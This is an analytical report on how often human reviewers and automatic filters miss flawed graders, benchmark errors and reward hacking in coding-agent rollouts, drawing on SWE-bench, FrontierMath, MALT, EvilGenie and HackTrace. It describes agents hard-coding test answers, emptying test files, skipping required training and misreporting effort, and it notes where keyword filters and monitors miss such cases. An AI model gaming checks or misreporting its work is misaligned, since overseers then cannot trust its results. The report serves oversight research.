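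Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions about long passages, for which they had enough human judgements to train a reward model. The 35 evaluators had three minutes per question. They accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained with this reward model and 65.1% afterwards. With a reward model built from more general preferences, the rates were 46.7% and 70.2%. When the researchers trained a model to be correct instead, its errors misled people far less often.

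Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. After fixing the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

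Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to see. It matters less for the miss rates, because the students still judged actual programs and their judgments were checked against a full set of tests. A flawed grader also makes training prone to reward hacking, so the 47.9% figure may be a poor guide to normal training but still a fair warning about rollouts from a bad environment. There, a reviewer who runs two or three simple tests may be repeating the checks the agent has learned to pass.

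### Developers who accepted insecure suggestions

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), thirty professional developers from three companies, twelve of them security specialists, wrote code for three small tasks. Ten had an assistant that wrote code from a description, ten had one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had none. The researchers set up both assistants to suggest insecure code without telling the developers, and they didn't ask anyone to review anything.

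The numbers in brackets in the table are the numbers of developers whose flaw came from the assistant's suggestion. One developer without an assistant failed to finish the encryption task.

| Flaw in the finished code | Assistant that wrote code | Assistant that completed lines | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
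| Open to SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Open to injected system commands | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

Developers with the code-writing assistant accepted 33 of 40 insecure suggestions. The harm is clearest for the weak encryption mode and command injection, which developers without an assistant usually avoided. No harm is visible for SQL injection, because nine out of ten developers introduced that flaw without an assistant.

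The few rejections don't all show that the developer recognized a flaw. Three developers with the code-writing assistant avoided the system-command flaw. One hadn't used the assistant for that task, another doubted that its code would work, and only the third described deliberately defending against the attack. Some developers in the group without an assistant also wrote secure code by chance. The only one in that group who prevented SQL injection did so by accident while fixing errors, and most of those who avoided the system-command flaw had left a setting at its safe default.

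Not every acceptance of flawed code shows that someone failed to see the flaw. Most of the security specialists said afterwards that they knew about the kinds of problem involved but had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time they had. All eight specialists who had an assistant ended up with an insecure key. Oh and colleagues found no clear advantage for specialists or for more experienced developers, but the groups were so small that they could have detected only a large one.

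Developers mostly skimmed the suggested code, ran it and submitted it if the output looked right. An engineer who builds a grader with an assistant could easily do the same, because a grader whose tests cover too little still gives a correct solution the expected reward. The engineer would have to try a wrong solution to see the problem.

### Whether help from a model raises recognition

Giving reviewers a model's list of suspected bugs should help if models catch bugs that people miss. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) tested this with 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. The developers carried out 72 reviews of programs that were 75 to 528 lines long and had up to seven planted problems each. They worked alone, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from a review that researchers had written to include every planted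 problem but presented as automatic.

Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, whether they worked alone or started from GPT-4's review. Those given a complete list of the problems usually reported everything on it. Most of the planted problems were issues such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. Only 22% in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs were functional defects, so the 50% figure doesn't show how often developers miss bugs.

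GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers working alone found 50%. If the two sets of finds had been independent, developers given the reviews would have found 1 − (0.58 × 0.50), or 71%, but they found only 50%. GPT-4 may have listed only problems that developers would have found anyway, or its list may have stopped developers from finding some that they would have noticed alone.

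The evidence favours the second explanation, at least in part. Developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines in total, while those with GPT-4's reviews commented on 371 and mostly stayed near the places it had marked. The assisted developers reported more problems (11.8 on average, compared with 7.7), but two outside developers judged GPT-4's additional problems to be less serious than the planted ones. The assisted reviews took no less time, and reviewers were no more confident in them.

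The result is imprecise because it rests on only 72 reviews. Under the paper's statistical model, GPT-4's help could have done anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a given problem. If a reviewer had a 50% chance of finding the problem without help, the chance with help could be anywhere from about 33% to 66%.

McAleese and colleagues, by contrast, found that contractors wrote more comprehensive reviews when they started from CriticGPT's. Their results may differ from those of Tufano and colleagues because the benefit depends on how good the tool is. In both experiments, people kept much of what the tool gave them and added little. CriticGPT was much better than the contractors at finding bugs, so starting from its reviews helped them, though their reviews were still no more comprehensive than its own. GPT-4's reviews were no better than those developers could write alone,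 so Tufano and colleagues saw no gain.

A smaller test by McAleese and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They showed contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, one right and one wrong, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. The contractors did worse on harder problems. Critiques didn't help them significantly, because the critic couldn't find the bugs either.

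Giving two reviewers the same automatic review also makes them less independent, so the second one helps less. If both start from its list and add nothing, the second finds nothing new. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automatic review only after the person has finished, so that the tool's findings add to the reviewer's own. This saves no time, but showing the automatic review first did not save time either.

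Developers who use these tools have noticed the risk. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of respondents often worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. They had no useful strategy for this problem, though they had some for the other serious problems they reported, such as inaccurate comments. Interviewees in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) feared that false alarms would distract them from real problems. These worries fit what Tufano and colleagues saw, though they aren't measurements.

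### Whether the gap between people and models still holds

Models now find far more bugs than they did in 2024. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave review agents 1,000 past changes to open-source projects that had each introduced a known bug. The agents didn't know there was a bug to find, and could look through the rest of the repository. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. An agent using a model from five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time.

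Yang and colleagues had no group of people review the same changes, so their benchmark can't show how large the gap is, but it does contain indirect evidence. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the project accepted the change. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that came to light only afterwards, having got past whatever review the project did. Each group made up half of the benchmark, but the researchers chose that mix, as with the Chromium OS sample, so the halves can't be combined into a human miss rate.

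The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on code from inside a large company. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can confirm only with knowledge of the wider project. The models may also have been trained on some of the open-source code, but they were not trained on the company's code. Agents, like people, had more trouble with large changes and with bugs that depend on distant parts of the program.

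Agents also tend to find different bugs than people do. *PROBE* (2026) gave ten models whole repositories to search, and none recovered more than 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. A panel of language models judged most of their other findings to be real. The models tended to find local faults, such as a wrong comparison, while the bugs that people had fixed more often involved inputs the program didn't fully handle. A low-coverage grader also fails to handle some inputs fully, so a model's strong results on ordinary bugs may overstate how well it would review graders.

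Some flaws can't be found without knowledge that isn't in the code. In a small test, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gave AI reviewers functions that were wrong only by the conventions of a field, such as an insurance calculation that always divided by 365 days. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. A person who knows the field would have an advantage in finding these flaws that a model can't gain by reading the code more carefully.

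Recent studies provide less evidence about how often people miss flaws. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers planted faults in code, labelled some of the code as model-written and tracked reviewers' eye movements. They didn't score whether reviewers found the faults, and they told reviewers this beforehand. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) covers 2,636 sessions in which students worked with generated code, some of it with planted bugs. It studies how students responded to the bugs and repaired them, not what share a reviewer would notice.

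The gap that OpenAI measured between models and people on short, self-contained code has probably widened, because models have improved and there is little reason to think people have. It is unclear which do better on long code that depends on knowledge of a project. OpenAI has meanwhile moved much of the work to models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding systems quickly produce more than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz, who also worked on the 2024 experiment, described a model that reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. More than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive, but that figure doesn't measure how many flaws it missed. Trębacz also named developers' overreliance on the model as a new risk.

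## Grader flaws found after expert review

Benchmarks for coding agents use the same kinds of graders as training environments, and experts have reviewed some of those graders twice. If the second review confirms a flaw in a grader that passed the first, the first reviewers missed it. Repeat audits therefore provide a count of misses on real graders with accidental flaws, which experiments with planted bugs can't.

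### How a second audit yields a minimum

Suppose reviewers examine a collection of graders, reject *R* and pass the rest. Auditors later check some of the graders that passed and confirm flaws in *M* of them. The reviewers missed at least *M* flawed graders, and possibly more, because the auditors didn't check every grader that passed and may have overlooked flaws in the ones they did.

A miss rate also requires the number of flawed graders that the first reviewers caught. That number can't exceed *R*, and it is smaller if they rejected some sound graders. This gives

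miss rate ≥ M / (M + R)

If reviewers reject 40 of 100 graders and auditors find flaws in 10 of the 60 that passed, the miss rate, meaning the share of flawed graders that reviewers passed, was at least 10 in 50, or 20%. The share of passed graders that have flaws is at least 10 in 60, or 17%. A developer about to train on the passed graders needs to know this second share, which depends on how many graders were flawed to begin with as well as on the reviewers' skill.

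### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a set of coding tasks in which an agent must fix a reported bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The grader's hidden tests include some that the project's developers wrote to check their own fix, and these sometimes require details that the bug report doesn't mention.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove tasks whose descriptions were too vague or whose tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI worked with 93 developers experienced in Python, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that its own engineers had labelled. Three developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks and rated the severity of each flaw from 0 to 3. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer rated either flaw 2 or 3, or reported another major problem.

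This rule eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, about 1,160. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of all tasks and to the description in 38.3%, so many tasks had both problems. About 539 tasks passed, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second audit, which covered 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced particular implementation details. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't request, and the other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

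One of the flawed tasks requires the agent to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails immediately. Another task comes from a change that fixed three separate problems in a mathematical function, and its tests cover all three even though the description covers only one. A reviewer could find either flaw by comparing the tests with the description, yet both tasks got past three reviewers.

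At least 82 of the tasks that experts had kept as sound, or 16.4% of the benchmark, were flawed. With *M* = 82 and *R* = 1,160, the miss rate of the 2024 review was at least 6.6%.

That minimum assumes that every rejection in 2024 was correct, which is unlikely. One severe score out of three was enough to drop a task, and OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict. For each sound task wrongly rejected, the review caught one fewer flawed task, which raises the miss rate.

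| Share of rejections that were right | Flawed tasks caught | Flawed tasks missed, at least | Miss rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,160 | 82 | 6.6% |
| 75% | 870 | 82 | 8.6% |
| 50% | 580 | 82 | 12.4% |
| 25% | 290 | 82 | 22.0% |

These are minimum rates for three reviewers with a veto each, and a lone reviewer would miss more. By the formula for several reviewers, three people who each miss 40% of flaws together miss 6.4%, if all flaws are equally visible. Giving each reviewer a veto also means rejecting many tasks. OpenAI could discard two-thirds of the tasks and still have 500 for its benchmark, but a developer who needs most of its environments for training would have to repair the rejected ones or raise the threshold for rejection.

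### Which tasks the auditors chose

The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. If it held for all 500 tasks, 297 would be flawed, which is probably far too many because overly strict tests are one reason a model fails a task. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, only 82 would be flawed, which is probably too few.

An earlier check gave a lower estimate. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions to the benchmark's leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of those tasks and judged 14 (35%) invalid. They extended that rate to the other unsolved tasks and to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page for its own test results, still cites that estimate, although it now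 labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's 82 tasks alone exceed the top of that range. Selection can't easily explain the gap, because Brand and Denain's tasks, which all five leading submissions failed, should, if anything, include more broken ones than OpenAI's, which o3 failed some of the time. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since at OpenAI's rate Brand and Denain would have found about 24 invalid tasks among their 40. They were also deliberately strict, to get an upper limit. However, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task, which gave it more chances to notice a problem.

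*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) examined all 500 tasks instead of selecting those that agents had failed. Two language models read each task's description and tests and judged whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. Both models flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. Among tasks with strong evidence of being sound, both models wrongly flagged the same 4%. At that rate, about 16 of the 117 would be false alarms, leaving roughly 100 tasks with overly strict tests. The number of false alarms could be higher, because nearly every leading agent had solved the sound tasks used to measure the error rate, and doubtful tasks are harder to judge.

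The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of them solved. So OpenAI had looked where this kind of flaw was most common. Using 100 misses instead of 82 raises the figure from 6.6% to only 7.9%, so doubts about the rejections in 2024 matter more than the tasks OpenAI left out, at least for flaws of this kind.

### Whether both reviews used the same standard

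In 2024, a score of 1 meant a minor problem, and a task could pass with three such scores. A developer who gave an overly strict test a 1 had seen the flaw but considered it tolerable, yet the repeat audit still counts this as a miss. OpenAI doesn't report the original scores of the 82 tasks, so some of these misses may reflect disagreement about severity rather than a failure to see the problem. The review as a whole still let those tasks through, but clearer instructions would probably do more to prevent such misses than closer reading.

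A second reviewer can also disagree with the first without either being wrong. METR (2026) asked four current maintainers of three open-source projects to review 47 human-written code changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written the changes, and they accepted only about 68%. On average they considered the changes about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor issues. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use.

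OpenAI's auditors answered a narrower question than whether they would accept a piece of code, and a second team confirmed each flaw, so their verdicts should be less arbitrary. If a third of the 82 tasks were still flagged only because the auditors applied a stricter standard, the minimum miss rate would fall from 6.6% to about 4.5%. The 6.6% figure could therefore be too high or too low, and it is a true minimum only for flaws that both groups of reviewers would have called serious.

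### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has larger tasks and adds written requirements to each bug report or feature request. It withdrew that recommendation after the July 2026 audit. In that audit, OpenAI's filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI put those 286 through two separate reviews.

In one review, AI agents explored each task's code, ran tests and studied failed attempts. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment, finding 200 tasks broken. In the other, five trained engineers examined each task's description, tests and reference solution and formed a view before consulting the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken.

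If the engineers were right, the agent-assisted review missed between 49 and 86 broken tasks, a miss rate of 20% to 35% among the flagged tasks alone. The number is a range because up to 37 of the 200 tasks the review flagged could be ones the engineers considered sound. If the agent-assisted review was right instead, the engineers raised at least 49 false alarms. OpenAI favours the first reading and describes the agent-assisted labels as conservative.

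The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the agent-assisted review chose them in 4.1% (about 30). If the engineers were right, the agent-assisted review recognized this flaw in at most 43% of the tasks that had it, though it may have called some of the others broken for a different reason. A researcher who mainly reads summaries is unlikely to notice a missing test that the agents haven't mentioned.

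Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit doesn't measure how many flaws the filter missed. The 34.1% that OpenAI gives for the engineers' verdicts is 249 out of 731, which counts all 445 as sound. If a tenth of them were flawed, the benchmark would have about 45 more broken tasks.

A later revision of the benchmark doesn't prove that OpenAI's filter missed any tasks of the kind OpenAI was looking for. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480, at least 194 of which were outside the 286 that the filter flagged. But for 228 of the 480, the only change specific to the task was to the grading set-up or environment, such as running only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. OpenAI may not have counted those tasks as broken, and the other 252 could all have been among the 286.

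### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, shows a much larger gap between successive reviews. Its grader checks the model's answer against a stored one, so a mathematician's mistake can make the grader wrong even if its code is correct.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in its benchmark for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviewers then checked a random subsample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

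In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a full human review before any new scores. The corrected version came out a month later. Its changelog, in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI described the errors as "small but critical" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

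The 2024 reviewers checked a random subsample, which avoided the selection problem in OpenAI's audit, but they still had to recognize the errors. If 42% of the problems they checked were flawed and they reported flaws in 5%, they caught about 12% of the flawed problems. If we count only the third of problems that Epoch first flagged as having fatal errors, they caught about 15%. A larger random sample would have made the 1-in-20 estimate more precise, but it would not have corrected for the errors reviewers missed.

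These rates are rough. Epoch added problems after the first announcement, and in 2026 it may have corrected errors that the earlier reviewers would have tolerated. Besiroglu and colleagues also don't give the size of the subsample. Still, the later figure is about eight times the earlier one, and these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. The original reviewers' miss rate is unknown because Epoch hasn't published how many flawed problems they caught before release.

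### Why false rejections are easier to notice

The flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified all made the grader reject correct work. Most of the errors in FrontierMath probably did the same, because scores rose for models across the board after the corrections, and the problems were designed so that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the stored answer. When a grader rejects correct work, it leaves a failed attempt that somebody may investigate. In the task about type hints, the error message includes the name of the missing function.

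An agent's failure is a useful clue that a test is flawed only if the agent usually succeeds. Suppose 10% of tasks have tests that reject every correct solution. An agent that solves 20% of the sound tasks fails 82% of all tasks, and bad tests account for only 12% of its failures. If it solves 95% of the sound tasks, it fails 14.5% of all tasks, and bad tests account for 69% of its failures. This may be one reason why flaws that experts missed in 2024 were found in 2026. The best models of 2024 solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, so their failures gave almost no evidence about which stored answers were wrong.

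Even then, someone has to find out why the attempt failed. METR had maintainers examine 31 patches (proposed code changes) that the tests in SWE-bench Verified had rejected, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task. That doesn't contradict OpenAI's count, because a patch can be wrong even when the task's test is too strict, and 27 tasks is a small sample.

An overly strict test can also go unnoticed when agents pass it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly request, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. An auditor who looks only at failed tasks would miss this kind of flaw until an agent without that memory failed the task.

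### Wrong work that looks like success

A low-coverage grader passes wrong solutions, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. Dan and colleagues describe a task that asks for a new cache, a component that stores results for reuse. The tests check only how the cache handles errors, so a version that never stores or returns anything would pass.

Dan and colleagues ran two kinds of audit. In the first, an AI agent compared each task's description with its tests and reference solution, and a person reviewed the results. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the second, a language model studied the failed attempts of four agent set-ups and flagged a task if the grader had rejected a reasonable solution. This audit flagged 54 tasks, only 15 of which the first had also flagged. Because the second audit examines only failed attempts, it can't find a task whose only fault is that wrong solutions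 pass. Dan and colleagues classified 34 tasks as having insufficient tests.

Neither review of SWE-bench Verified gives even a minimum rate for flaws that let wrong solutions pass. In 2024, developers scored two questions, one about unfair descriptions and one about tests that reject valid solutions. They could mention tests that were easy to cheat only in a free-text field for other major problems. The 2026 audit started from failures and reported no figure for low-coverage tests. The minimum of 6.6% is therefore almost entirely about flaws that reject correct work.

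Researchers who looked for wrong patches among those that had passed found many. *SWE-ABS* strengthens the benchmark's tests by generating plausible wrong patches and writing tests that reject them. Aggarwal and Hu report that these tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor tried to write a new test for each passing patch that the patch would fail but the reference fix would pass, and succeeded for 26.8% of the patches.

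Other counts are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites a count of tasks instead of patches, in which agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks without addressing the reported problem.

Part of this range comes from differences in what counts as a wrong patch, since a patch can differ harmlessly from the reference fix. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that somebody still has to check each difference against what the task required. Otherwise, an auditor trying to expose wrong patches can end up adding overly strict tests.

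Low test coverage is easier to prove than a test that rejects correct patches. Aggarwal and Hu point out that one wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test, whereas a patch that fails may simply be wrong. An auditor who suspects that a grader has low coverage can therefore check by writing a wrong solution and running the grader on it. To know which graders to suspect, the auditor needs a sample that includes tasks the agents appear to have solved.

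## People reading agent rollouts

When a grader accepts wrong work, the score looks the same as it would for correct work, but the rollout may still show how the agent earned it. Developers therefore have people read both the graders and the rollouts. Researchers have mostly had people label rollouts to test automatic detectors, so they measured how often these readers agreed with one another or with a model. Agreement can put a limit on how accurate the readers were, but it doesn't measure how often they recognized flaws.

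### What a reader has to decide

A reader has to follow what the agent did over many steps, because a late command can replace work that looked sound earlier. The reader also has to compare what the agent claims with what happened. METR gives an example in MALT, a dataset of labelled rollouts it released in October 2025. An agent reported that it couldn't train a model to the required accuracy despite extensive efforts, and that it kept running into time limits. The agent had used only 50.2% of its token budget, and people and other models had completed the task.

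In another MALT rollout, the agent had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. It put a link to the original model where the newly trained one should have been. A reader who checked only that the output existed would not notice that the agent had skipped the training.

The reader also has to decide whether a shortcut was legitimate, and people can reasonably disagree. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a programming problem with many valid answers for which the tests accept only one, the pair 20250126 and 1. An agent that writes this pair into its program has answered correctly but has also copied the answer from the tests. Gabor and colleagues count such cases as reward hacking and acknowledge that others could call them benign. They treat a different shortcut as a "heuristic solution", a lesser fault. In one example, the agent Claude Code solved a problem properly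 for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for everything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0.

Rollouts also contain the agent's explanations, which can mislead a reader. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found that language models often excused a hack if the user in the rollout had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it did. People may make this error just as easily, but the researchers studied it only in models.

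### Reading times and agreement in TRACE

Deshpande and colleagues' TRACE benchmark contains 517 synthetic rollouts, averaging about 26 messages each. A coding agent wrote them as instructed, some with a specified kind of reward hack and some without any. Three software engineers independently judged whether each rollout was realistic, whether it contained a hack, what kind of hack it was, and how hard it was to tell.

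The difficulty ratings also give a rough idea of reading time. On the five-point scale, a 2 meant a few minutes, a 3 about 15 minutes and a 4 at least half an hour. The average was 2.5, so a typical rollout probably took between a few minutes and 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 34 working weeks to read the 8,229 rollouts in MALT that nobody has checked. Those rollouts come from software and research tasks and may well take longer to read.

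The engineers accepted about 81% of the rollouts and rejected roughly 120. They more often rejected rollouts with subjective hacks, such as deliberately inefficient code or interference with the running program. The 81% doesn't measure how often they recognized hacks, because an engineer could reject a rollout for being unrealistic, for lacking the hack it was supposed to contain, or for containing a hack the engineer couldn't see. Rejections for the last reason are misses, and they remove the missed hacks from the benchmark. The instructions for each rollout named the hack in advance, so comparing the instructions with the engineers' verdicts would show how many hacks they missed.

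Deshpande and colleagues describe people as strong at detecting hacks, including those that reviewers must understand the task's purpose to recognize. But people also supplied the benchmark's correct answers, so a high human score partly reflects agreement among people.

To measure agreement, they used *Cohen's kappa*, written κ, which corrects for the agreement two readers would reach by chance:

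κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each reader reports a hack. If two readers each report a hack in a random half of the rollouts, they will agree half the time. A κ of 1 means they always agree, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when hacks are rare. Suppose two readers each report 50 of 1,000 rollouts, and 35 of the rollouts are reported by both. They agree on 97% of the rollouts, but they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so κ is only 0.68. If each had reported half of the rollouts, the same 97% agreement would give a κ of 0.94.

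The text on TRACE gives agreement between readers (κ) as 0.82, but a table in the same paper assigns that value to the type of hack and gives 0.776 for whether a rollout contained a hack at all. The second figure is more relevant to misses. If readers reported hacks in about half of the rollouts, a κ of 0.776 means that two readers disagreed on about 11% of them. One reader is wrong in each disagreement, so the average reader gave the wrong verdict on at least 5.6% of rollouts. Some of those errors would be false alarms rather than misses. The true error rate could be much higher, because this minimum excludes rollouts that both readers got wrong.

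### Agreement without recognition

Two readers can agree perfectly and still miss half of the flaws. Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts contain a hack, and each reader catches ten of them with no false alarms. The readers agree perfectly if they catch the same ten and less if they catch different ones, but each misses ten hacks either way.

| Hacks both readers recognize | Agreement | κ | Hacks at least one recognizes |
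|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 10 of 20 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 15 of 20 |
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 | 20 of 20 |

Every reader in the table has a recognition rate of 50%, but the pair with the highest agreement (κ) finds the fewest hacks. A manager who chose reviewers for their agreement could end up with people who have the same gaps in knowledge. But readers who guess or raise many false alarms also disagree often, so a low κ isn't a good sign in itself.

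High agreement helps show that readers apply a definition consistently. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short rollouts in which a small language model, Qwen3-8B, had up to three attempts at a programming problem. A larger model, GPT-5.4, had labelled most of the rollouts, and simple rules had labelled the rest. An annotator who didn't know the labels then judged 305 rollouts.

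The annotator agreed with the labels 97.0% of the time on whether a rollout contained a shortcut (κ = 0.94). Agreement on the exact category was only 78.5%, mainly because similar categories were hard to tell apart. For example, a program that prints the expected output for one test input could count as hard-coding or as special-casing. These confusions would matter to someone studying how agents cheat, but a developer who only wants to withhold the reward could ignore most of them.

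Most of the nine disagreements about whether there was a shortcut also concerned definitions. In five, the agent changed the expected outputs in a test file or made the file invalid, and the annotator didn't count this as a shortcut. Two were borderline cases of special-casing. In the other two, GPT-5.4 reported a shortcut because the program always printed the same answer, but that answer was correct for every possible input.

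The annotator used a language model to help read the code but made every decision. This makes the audit less independent, because two language models may overlook the same thing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the audit checks the labels but doesn't measure their error rate. They also chose the 305 rollouts to cover every category, so the 97% applies to that mix of categories rather than to the whole collection.

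The annotator's task was also easier than reading a typical agent rollout. Each attempt was at most 600 tokens long, and the labels concern the final code and tests rather than everything the agent did. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well people would read a record of two hours of an agent's work.

### Readers who see only what a filter flags

Because reading takes so long, researchers usually let automatic filters choose what people read. Gabor and colleagues did this for EvilGenie, a set of 154 hard programming problems in which agents could read and change the tests. They hid some tests from the agents, checked whether agents had edited the test files, and had language models judge the solutions. People then reviewed 27 cases, nearly all flagged by at least one of these methods, and spot-checked some of the rest.

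The reviewers were good at removing false alarms. Of 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, they judged seven to be reward hacking and three to be heuristic solutions. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The check for edited files flagged Google's Gemini CLI five times for deleting the test script, but each time the agent had already passed the tests and was apparently tidying up.

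The filters also missed cases that a reviewer could catch. Three heuristic solutions from Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the tests didn't include the inputs on which those solutions failed. Some attempts to hard-code answers failed even the visible tests, so a team that reads only successful rollouts would overlook them.

GPT-5, one of the judging models, missed none of the known hacks on the clearly specified problems. However, a miss could be discovered only if another method flagged the same solution or a spot check found it. Gabor and colleagues would have counted a hack that escaped all of these checks as honest work. They consider this unlikely but describe their rate of reward hacking as a lower bound. The result therefore shows that GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on the cases they examined, but not that it caught every hack.

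A filter can leave most rollouts unread. METR's employees and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the 10,919 rollouts in MALT and found behaviour of interest in 1,676. METR had prompted the agent to misbehave in 1,505 of those, so about 171 were natural cases, including 103 of reward hacking. METR presumed the other 8,229 rollouts were benign because it hadn't prompted misbehaviour in them and its searches hadn't found any.

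METR expects about 6% of those presumptions to be wrong, which would mean about 490 natural cases among the unread rollouts. Readers would then have found 171 of about 660 natural cases, or 26%, even if they recognized every case they saw. This figure is rough, because METR chose which rollouts to include and warns that the frequency of its labels doesn't reflect how often agents behave this way. Many of the 490 may also be minor, such as an agent giving up early.

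The 6% also depends on how well the readers recognized bad rollouts. If the people who checked supposedly benign rollouts recognized only half of the bad ones, the true figure would be about 12%, or nearly 1,000 rollouts. The second reviewers of FrontierMath seem to have underestimated its error rate because they missed some of the errors.

Filters also affect which kinds of hack reviewers find. METR looked for unusual scores and for words such as "hack" and "exploit", and had models help sort the rollouts. A hack with an ordinary score and none of those words could easily have gone unread. When METR tested automatic monitors on the reviewed rollouts, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad rollouts at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Both monitors and people might do worse on hacks that METR's searches missed.

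HackTrace offers a more direct measurement, because Jiang and colleagues checked rollouts their filter had skipped. The filter had sent GPT-5.4 only rollouts that passed the visible tests or changed them, and had left out solutions shorter than 20 characters. They then had GPT-5.4 judge a random sample of 1,000 skipped rollouts from the version in which agents could edit the tests, and it found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of those, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file without writing any solution, so the length rule had excluded some of the most blatant cases in the collection.

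Further checking raised the number of known shortcuts by 8,413 to 34,273, so the first filter had missed about a quarter of them. Someone who read only what this filter let through would never have seen an emptied test file, though they would probably have recognized one at once.

A team can detect this problem by having people read some unflagged rollouts chosen at random. If 6% of them are bad, a reader who recognizes every bad one must read 49 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a reader who recognizes half of the bad ones must read 99. The blind audit of HackTrace included 30 of the rollouts that rules had labelled as free of shortcuts, and the annotator agreed with all 30 labels. If 6% of such rollouts were bad, a random sample of 30 would still contain no bad ones about 16% of the time.

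### Tools that choose what to read

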